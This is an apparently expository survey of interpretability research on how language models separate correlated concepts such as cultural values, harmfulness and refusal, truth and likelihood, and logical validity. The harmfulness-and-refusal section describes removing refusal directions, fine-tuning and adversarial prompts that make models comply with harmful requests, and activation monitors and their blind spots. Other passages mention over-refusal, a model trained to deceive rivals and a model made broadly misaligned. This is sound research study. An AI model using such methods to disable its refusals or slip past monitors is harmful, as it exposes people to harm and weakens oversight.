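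A model can use English words internally without assuming an American culture. For example, it can represent the Japanese word for pumpkin with a vector close to the English word's and still know that pumpkins in Japan are green. *Double Trouble* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training languages affect content. The study compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and a second language, measuring where each placed English concepts such as "wedding dress" between opposite meanings. In 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than the English-only models differed from one another. Since the inputs were in English, the language of the prompt can't explain the shift. It may reflect cultural differences between the texts, or only differences in how the two languages divide up meanings.

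*Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal paths that models use to answer equivalent questions. The paths overlapped more for questions about different countries in the same language than for questions about the same country in different languages. But questions about North and South Korea had low overlap even though the language was the same, so the paths also depend on the country. Path overlap doesn't measure the angle between two directions, since a model can process separate concepts with the same components.

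### Two cultural values that move together

Cultural concepts can also be correlated with one another when the language is fixed. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) examines two such concepts from the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries. The first is an axis from traditional to secular values, which includes how important God is in a person's life. The second is an axis from survival to self-expression values, which includes trust in other people and willingness to sign petitions. The two are separable, since a devout person can sign petitions.

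They turned the survey questions into 600 English dilemmas, each with two options. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. They scored a model's position on an axis by the probability it gave to each option. To build the steering vector for secular values, they took the internal vector for a dilemma followed by the secular option, subtracted the vector for the same dilemma followed by the traditional option, and averaged over the dilemmas. They built the self-expression vector the same way.

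Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with an entanglement ratio:

E = |change on the other axis| / |change on the intended axis|

If steering moves a model one unit towards secular values and 0.77 units along the self-expression axis, the ratio E is 0.77. E would be zero if the steering caused no movement along the self-expression axis.

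| Model | Vector only | Vector and a description of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The ratio measures side effects, not the cosine between two directions. It leaves out the direction of the side effect and depends on the units of the two axes. Doubling the length of one axis's scale would halve the ratio for steering along that axis and double it for steering along the other.

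Part of the coupling could come from the values themselves. The two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries in the survey, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror a real dependency. If the axes have the same spread, a country one unit more secular than average should be about 0.47 units higher than average on self-expression. The ratios for steering with the vector alone are well above this, so the correlation would not fully explain them even if the models had learned it perfectly. The choice of survey questions may add to the coupling. Attitudes to abortion count towards one axis and attitudes to homosexuality towards the other, so a model with a single concept of tolerance would move on both.

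The leakage may also come from how the steering vectors are estimated. If the options often differ on both axes, each vector will contain some of the other value. For example, someone who supports elective holidays may be less religious, but may also care more about individual choice, which belongs to the other axis. Dang and colleagues checked that the dilemmas matched their intended topics and were realistic, but those checks would not detect this problem. Dilemmas that hold one value fixed while varying the other would remove much of the leakage.

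The model may also infer one value from the other. If so, a prompt that describes the country's typical survey answers should remove most of the coupling, because the model would no longer have to guess. The description clearly reduced the ratio only for Llama, and the ratio stayed above 0.5 in all three models. This suggests overlapping directions or leaky vectors, although a model may give the description little weight when the steering contradicts it.

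The ratio also varied with the subject of the dilemma. When the country was described, Llama's ratio was 0.36 for legal dilemmas and 0.83 for workplace ones. A fixed angle between the two value directions would not explain such a large difference.

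## Harmfulness and refusal

Whether a request is harmful is a separate question from whether a chat model refuses it. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones (over-refusal). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Llama 3 chat model that would not answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

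Harmfulness and refusal are correlated by design, unlike gender and occupation, because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. The three chat models in the study refused 96–100% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, the difference between its mean representations of the two kinds of request is u + 0.96v, where u is its direction for harmfulness and v its direction for refusal. This difference mixes the two directions in almost equal parts.

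In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction, computed from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, controls refusal in chat models. Strengthening it makes the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them refuse far less. These results did not show whether the direction represents harmfulness, refusal or both.

Harmfulness is also supposed to cause refusal. Steering a model towards "harmful" should therefore make it refuse more often even if the two directions are orthogonal. A more informative test is to steer the model towards refusal and check whether it then rates the request as more harmful.

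The two concepts may be separate because models learn them at different times. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3, whose developers publish copies saved during training. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. But the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. Moral content is broader than harmfulness, but the result suggests that a model learns about harm from ordinary text and learns to refuse afterwards.

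### Two positions in the prompt

A chat model reads each request inside a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the internal vectors at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, just before the reply. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Vectors at both positions can contain information from the whole request.

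At each position, they computed the average vector of the harmful requests the model refused and the average vector of the harmless requests it accepted. They then used cosine similarity to find which average was closer to each harmful request the model accepted and each harmless request it refused.

| Type of request | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the template |
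|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The vectors therefore group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. The pattern held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

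These requests serve the same purpose as the male nurses and female engineers in the earlier example. A harmful request that the model accepted resembles refused harmful requests in content and accepted harmless requests in outcome, so its position in the representation space shows whether harmfulness or refusal matters more.

A well-trained model rarely accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The models refused almost everything in two of the standard collections, so Zhao and colleagues also used Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, to find harmful requests that the models accepted. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words. Accepted harmful requests may be milder than refused ones, which could partly explain why their representations resemble those of harmless requests at the end of the template, but not why they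 resemble those of harmful requests at the end of the request.

The comparison shows which concept has the larger effect at each position, but not that the other has no effect. Suppose harmfulness moves the vector a units in one direction and refusal moves it b units in a perpendicular direction. An accepted harmful request is then b units from the refused harmful average and a units from the accepted harmless average. It is closer to the refused harmful average whenever a is greater than b, even if b is large.

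Other evidence suggests that harm information is still present at the end of the template. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a linear probe at the last prompt token distinguished ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of a category above a random example outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The data contained only harmful requests, so the probe could not succeed just by separating harmful from harmless ones.

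### Steering and the reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction as differences of means, the first at the end of the request and the second at the end of the template. For both directions, the models had refused most of the harmful requests used. The two contrasts were therefore almost the same, and the directions differ mainly because they were computed at different positions.

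In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that the two concepts are separate, because a model could represent a single concept differently at different positions. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 in OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. When both directions came from the end of the request, their cosine similarity was 0.977, which the paper attributes to overlap between the contrasts used to find them.

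Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases at the best layer, and the refusal direction produced them in 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. These results don't separate the two concepts, since a model can refuse because its refusal direction is active or because it has detected harm.

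To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the usual word for refusing has a different meaning. After the request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the request as more harmful should become less likely to answer "No", whereas a model with a stronger tendency to refuse should become more likely to.

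| Steering applied to a harmless request | Ordinary reply | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Towards harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Towards refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly stays "No" |

For harmful requests, steering Qwen2 away from harmfulness made it answer "No", while steering it away from refusal did not. Llama 3 gave similar results. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect the reply without changing the model's judgment of harm, as one would expect if it judges harm first and then decides whether to refuse.

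The size of the effect depended on the kind of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, steering Qwen2 with the direction for that category changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases. The direction for political campaigning did so in 32%, and the average direction over all categories in 52%. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. "Harmfulness" may therefore be a family of related concepts, while the refusal directions for these categories are more alike.

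The reply-inversion comparison is flawed because Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the question and the template. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. That fits their conclusion, since a direction that changed the model's judgment of the request should have an effect there. But it also means the two directions differ in where they act as well as in what they represent. The refusal direction might also simply favour negative words such as "No", which this task can't distinguish from a tendency to refuse.

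A later replication by Reblitz-Richardson was only partly successful. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test that matched the size of the steering vectors and compared them with random directions, the harmfulness direction changed none of Llama's answers, though it pushed them slightly towards "safe".

### The overlap depends on the layer and the model

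*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal in the late layers. The paper reports the same overall structure in five model families. A study of a single layer would therefore have called the concepts entangled at layer 12 but separate at layer 27.

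*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a different pattern in a multilingual model. The change in the vector that accompanied refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction at every layer. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, while the refusal-related change grew much larger towards the final layers. This would allow the model to detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

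A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separation at the end of the template than elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that the vectors there vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, compared with more than 33 at positions within the text in the three models with reported figures. In 15 dimensions, the typical cosine between unrelated directions is about 0.26. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction and a direction for moral approval had a cosine of 0.10, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. But two unrelated directions would often have a cosine that small, so this is weak evidence that the model separates the concepts.

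Interventions provide better evidence, and they suggest that models differ. Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy at moral judgment (0.75 before and 0.73 after), but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.75 to 0.60. Removing random directions from Llama left its accuracy at about 0.75. Refusal and moral judgment are therefore entangled under intervention in Llama, although their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08.

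Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on by swapping parts of the internal vectors between matched requests. In OLMo-3, swapping only the harmfulness direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. Swapping 16 directions of moral content transferred 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of that on moral judgment. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, although with 42 pairs of requests the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgment included zero. In Llama, swapping moral content transferred 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for harmfulness alone, so its refusals seem to use broader moral information.

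### One refusal direction or several?

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 sets of requests in Gemma-2-9B. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

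These cosines don't rule out a single refusal direction, because each of the 11 estimates may partly reflect the topics of its requests. If each estimate were the sum of a shared refusal component v and a topic component of the same length, orthogonal to v and to the other topic components, any two estimates would have a cosine of 0.5.

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 50 requests of each of the four kinds: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmless and accepted. Steering with any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. With each direction, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. None of the directions made the model better at telling the two apart, as one would expect if they control refusal and not the judgment of harm.

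At these strengths, the model refuses nearly everything, which would hide differences between the directions. The wording of the refusals did differ, with some directions leading to moral objections and others to statements that the request was unclear. After the safety direction was removed, the model still refused many incomplete or unsupported requests, which suggests that refusal has several components.

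Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimizing their effect on the model's replies, instead of averaging vectors. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five orthogonal directions that each controlled refusal, as did any mixture of them with positive weights.

They also found that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one refusal direction reduced the amount of another, orthogonal direction in the model's later layers, and vice versa. This can happen because each layer computes new values from the previous layer's vector. Suppose u and v are orthogonal directions, and a layer adds half the amount of u in its input along v. Removing u before this layer then reduces v after it.

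Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change the cosine between the other and the model's vectors at any layer. The team found several refusal directions that approximately meet this criterion.

Harmfulness and refusal should fail this test in a model that works as intended. If removing the harmfulness direction had no effect on refusal, the model would be refusing for some other reason, such as the wording of the request. Developers want the model's judgment of harm to influence refusal, but not the other way around.

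### Harm or alarming wording?

Even after harmfulness is separated from refusal, the remaining direction may still represent the typical wording of harmful requests rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the vectors of harmful and benign requests from standard datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but much less accurate on other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified only 15% of AdvBench requests correctly. A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

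They then rewrote harmful requests to make the content harmless while keeping the grammar the same, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe correctly classified only 21% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as benign. When they paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

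These probes used the last token in the last layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged their harmfulness score over all layers at the end of the request. Their score also classified refused XSTest questions much more accurately, possibly because their harmless examples included other XSTest questions. Without such examples, training does not teach a probe to ignore words like "kill".

### Telling over-refusal from recognized harm

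If a model's harmfulness score is low but it refuses, the refusal is probably a mistake. If the score is high and the model complies, the problem is how the model uses that information. Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector named Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if its vectors are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The table gives accuracy on requests that each chat model handled wrongly.

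| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

A detector that called everything harmless would score 100% on the first kind of request and 0% on the second, so the two results need to be read together. Latent Guard averages 97% across both for Llama 2, 69% for Llama 3 and 73% for Qwen2, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence that these models recognize harmful requests even when they comply with them is therefore strong for Llama 2 and modest for the other two.

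The detector also worked poorly on unfamiliar data. On a collection of harmful texts from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20–51%, depending on the category. Adding a few examples (such as 50) from the relevant category raised this to 83–95%. So a low harmfulness score on an unfamiliar kind of request is weak evidence that the request is safe.

Refusal rates alone can't show why a model has stopped refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it without acting on it. More or better safety data would address the first problem, while the second requires repairing the link between recognition and refusal. Fine-tuning can break that link. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests, the harmfulness score at the end of the request barely changed, so a monitor using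 the score would still have flagged the requests.

Some adversarial prompts also lower the harmfulness score. Chua and colleagues studied three kinds that made models comply. The first lowered the refusal score and left the harmfulness score high, the second lowered the harmfulness score and left the refusal score high, and the third lowered both. Because models complied with the second kind despite a high refusal score, that score does not fully measure whether a model will refuse.

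They then averaged the vectors over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed new directions for harmfulness and refusal. For two of the three kinds of prompt, both scores were high again once the model began writing the harmful reply. For the third, the scores were moderate but still distinguishable from those of benign replies. A monitor that reads the vectors during the reply could therefore catch some cases that a check of the prompt would miss.

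The same researchers also developed HARC, a fine-tuning method that links the two concepts more closely. It trains a model so that harmful requests and replies activate both directions and harmless ones activate neither. HARC reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. It also made the two directions much more similar in the layers it targeted. Such overlap can make a model safer, but it would also make the two scores disagree less often, and their disagreement reveals over-refusal.

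## Truth and likelihood

People mostly try to write true things, so a true statement is usually more likely to appear in text than a false one. For example, "Paris is in France" is far more common than "Paris is in Japan". If a researcher fits a probe to true and false statements like these, the probe could get every label right by measuring how likely each statement is. Truth and likelihood differ when a statement is true but unlikely, or false but likely.

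| | Likely in text | Unlikely in text |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in Japan" |
| False | "Bats are blind" | "Paris is in Japan" |

The false claim that bats are blind is common in text because many people believe it, and the true claim that Paris is not in Japan is rare because few people have any reason to write it. Common misconceptions and pointless denials therefore help separate truth from likelihood, just as examples of male nurses and female engineers help separate gender from occupation.

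A model might represent truth even though training only rewards it for predicting the next word. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. This lowered its loss, because a false statement is a sign that the next one will be false too. But an improbable statement could also be a sign that the next one will be false, so this mechanism doesn't guarantee that a truth direction encodes truth separately from likelihood.

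### Likelihood, plausibility and belief

The likelihood of a statement is the probability a particular model assigns to its words. It depends on grammar, length and the rarity of the words as well as on the content. Plausibility depends only on the content, and usually means how well the content fits what we know about the world, though some researchers call a statement plausible only if it is true.

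Belief is hard to define for a language model. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use the word for a combination of how a truth probe scores a statement, whether the model stands by it when challenged, and whether the model reasons from it. They don't claim that models literally hold beliefs.

A probe's labels record the facts, but the model's vectors can only contain what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier probes for treating the two as the same. If a model has learned that bats are blind, a probe that tracked its beliefs perfectly would classify that statement as true, which would count as an error when checked against the facts. A misconception is therefore a fair test of a truth probe only if the model gives the right answer when asked directly. The paper also notes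 that many probes output a distance from a decision boundary, which is not a degree of belief.

### Scoring a truth probe on the unusual cases

Suppose a test set contains 400 likely truths, 400 unlikely falsehoods, 100 likely falsehoods and 100 unlikely truths. The proportions are the same as in the nurse example, so truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.6. A probe's accuracy on this set depends on what it responds to.

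| The probe responds to | 800 usual statements | 200 unusual statements | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Truth and likelihood equally, guessing when they conflict | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Truth only, with many errors | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The noisy truth probe has the lowest overall accuracy, although it is the only one that responds to truth alone. A probe can have 90% overall accuracy and still be no better than guessing when truth and likelihood conflict. The relevant measure is accuracy on the unusual statements, which lie off the diagonal of the first table. The test needs both likely falsehoods and unlikely truths, since a probe could otherwise succeed by calling everything false.

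The training data need unusual cases too. Jayabahu (2026) makes this point in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and reverse it for a rival. When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted only to those conversations gets the same labels for both concepts, so its scores could reflect either. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

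In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, a probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1, so the low score did not mean that the model no longer represented the truth. However, the prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may only detect a copy of it. The game is also much simpler than judging facts about the world.

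On a test set of only likely falsehoods and unlikely truths, the labels "true" and "likely" are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and likelihood add up to 1. A truth AUROC well below 0.5 is good evidence that the probe has learned likelihood or something close to it.

### The 2023 datasets

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known early work on this problem. Previous studies had trained probes to detect truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that one set of probes failed on statements containing the word "not" (as cited in Marks and Tegmark, 2023). This suggested that the probes had found something that merely coincided with truth in their training data.

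Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and negated copies of them. They measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.85 |
| The same, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their translations | 0.95 |
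| The same, negated | −0.89 |

The correlation between truth and likelihood reverses for negated statements because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe fitted to this set learns likelihood without truth labels.

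In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly orthogonal to the direction for their negations. This looks like evidence against a single truth direction, but Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and the close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose truth moves the vector a units along u, and association moves it b units along an orthogonal direction v. Among the ordinary statements, the true ones also have the association, so the difference of means is a·u + b·v. Among the negated statements, the false ones have it, so the difference is a·u − b·v. The cosine between the two differences is

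(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If truth and association are equally strong, the cosine between the two directions is 0, even though the model has a single truth direction that works for both sets. The directions are nearly opposite if association is much stronger and nearly parallel if truth is much stronger. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions were opposite in the early layers, then orthogonal, then aligned. Averaging the two differences cancels association and leaves a·u, so fitting a probe to statements and their negations together removes the leakage from association.

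Their probes behaved roughly as this account predicts. Adding negated statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The likelihood probe was accurate on the translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. The models' vectors therefore contain information about truth that likelihood doesn't provide.

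The steering results separate the two concepts less clearly. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2-13B a statement, asked whether it was true or false, and shifted its internal vectors along a probe's direction. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident in a false statement as it normally is in a true one. The difference of means from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and the one from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. They call the likelihood direction a "surprisingly good baseline" and couldn't explain why it worked so well. The steered statements were the Spanish translations, where a model could usually judge truth correctly from likelihood. Negated translations would be a better test, because a model that judges them correctly can't be relying on likelihood in the same way.

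Negated statements help separate truth from likelihood, but not from common belief. "Paris is not in Japan" is unlikely text, but it is both true and commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### Negation and question answering across models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether all models have a consistent truth direction. They used eight Llama models and statements on six topics, including cities and Spanish translations. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

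| Models | Topics where the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, and that earlier failures came from the models, not the probing methods. The trend is clear, but an AUROC above 0.5 is a low bar for success. The failures could also come from how the probes were trained. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't distinguish truth from association, so in the notation above it finds something like a·u + b·v. It would fail on negated statements whenever b is larger than a, even if the model had a truth direction that a probe trained on both kinds of statement could find.

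As a control, probes were also trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This shows that the probes detect something the model learned in training, but a model also learns likelihood in training, so the probes could be detecting likelihood rather than truth.

Question answering is a harder test. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each trivia question 20 times and used a probe trained on simple statements to pick out the correct answers. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

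The wrong answers in this test are falsehoods to which the model assigned enough probability to produce them, so they resemble misconceptions. The probe rejected only about a third of them. It may have responded partly to likelihood, but the model may also have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, in which case no probe of its beliefs could have rejected the wrong answers. Limiting the test to questions that the model usually gets right could separate these two explanations.

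### Statements that people used to believe

Outdated beliefs are falsehoods that people once had good reason to write. Sturgeon and colleagues used them to study what happens inside a model when it plays a historical character. For each of 15 characters, they generated 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin. They also generated 120 statements on similar topics that the character would have known to be false.

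In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe separated outdated beliefs from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth probe's direction. A cosine near zero is weak evidence in such a large space, and the truth probe's scores are more informative. They averaged +0.41 for statements that were true and accepted at the time, −1.10 for outdated beliefs and −0.97 for other falsehoods. If the truth probe had responded to whether people ever believed a statement, outdated beliefs should have scored higher than other falsehoods, but they scored slightly lower.

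Role-play also makes a falsehood more likely without making it true. A model playing Darwin will readily assert things it would otherwise deny. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 300 answers in the style of each character. Fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When told that many experts disagreed, the model defended these beliefs 14% of the time.

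Training that made the model broadly misaligned had a larger effect. It raised the truth scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Among the characters' false beliefs, the rate of defence rose with the statement's truth score, from about 7% at one standard deviation below the mean to 27% at one standard deviation above it.

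The role had some effect on the truth score, however. When a system prompt told the model to be a particular character, the average score fell by 0.91 for the character's false beliefs and by 1.88 for the other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the probe was not just detecting what the character would say, because the direction for that is orthogonal to the truth direction. But the truth probe itself measured this difference, so playing the character must have moved the two kinds of falsehood by different amounts along the truth direction. They acknowledge that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

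### Valid arguments and true conclusions

Truth is also correlated with logical validity, since most valid arguments that people write have true conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies the two concepts in ten models, calling a conclusion plausible if it is factually true. Its 1,280 syllogisms cover all four combinations of validity and plausibility. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion.

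The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly, with and without reasoning step by step first.

| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |

The immediate answers were about 99% accurate when validity and truth agreed and 64% accurate when they conflicted. Bertolazzi and colleagues call this difference the content effect. It was 0.348 on a scale where 1 means that truth completely determines the model's judgment of validity, and reasoning reduced it to 0.096.

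They computed a validity vector from the syllogisms and a truth vector from the conclusions alone, each as a difference of means. In the layers where steering worked, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The validity vector had much lower cosine similarity with the vectors for two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. In some late layers, adding the truth vector often reversed the model's judgments of validity, and adding the validity vector often reversed its judgments of truth.

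Part of this overlap comes from how Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the validity vector. They sorted the arguments by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, about 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B immediately called valid had true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. The estimated validity vector would then be u + 0.35v, where u stands for validity and v for truth. Even if u and v were orthogonal and equally long, this vector would have a cosine of 0.33 with v.

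Leakage can't explain all of the overlap. For answers given after step-by-step reasoning, the same calculation predicts a cosine of only about 0.1, but across the models the measured cosines did not differ significantly between immediate and reasoned answers. Leakage does weaken the finding that models with more similar vectors had larger content effects. A larger content effect puts more of the truth direction into the estimated validity vector, so this relationship would appear even if every model kept the two concepts separate.

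The vectors may also share a component for answering affirmatively. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed them just before the model's answer, and steering worked only in the late layers, where "valid" and "true" may both resemble "yes". The control tasks don't rule this out, because neither has such a clear affirmative answer. Asking some of the questions in reverse, such as whether an argument is flawed, would separate agreement from validity. The reply-inversion task did something similar for refusal and harmfulness.

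Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 by adding the difference between the model's average vectors on the two tasks. This made the model's judgments less dependent on truth, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. With equal numbers of conflicting and non-conflicting cases, these figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% on the conflicting cases and fell from 99% to about 86% on the others.

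They suggest that the conflation comes from training text, where models rarely see valid arguments with false premises. They did not test this explanation.

### Grammatical but implausible sentences

Grammaticality is also correlated with likelihood, but it seems easier to isolate. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) computed differences of means between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

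One experiment reversed the usual correlation between grammaticality and likelihood in the training data by taking the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and the grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that learned likelihood from this data would treat probable sentences as ungrammatical and do badly on ordinary ones. But accuracy on new datasets barely changed, and the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 percentage points.

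They also tested probes fitted to plausible sentences on implausible ones, in which the verbs take subjects or objects that make no sense. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 points, and by no more than 4.34 points in any model. A probe that tracked how acceptable a sentence sounds should have done much worse, because all the implausible sentences sound odd. But the probes weren't completely specific to grammar. Grammar probes succeeded in about 11% of tests on detecting properties such as truth or plausibility, compared with 56% of tests on other grammatical contrasts.

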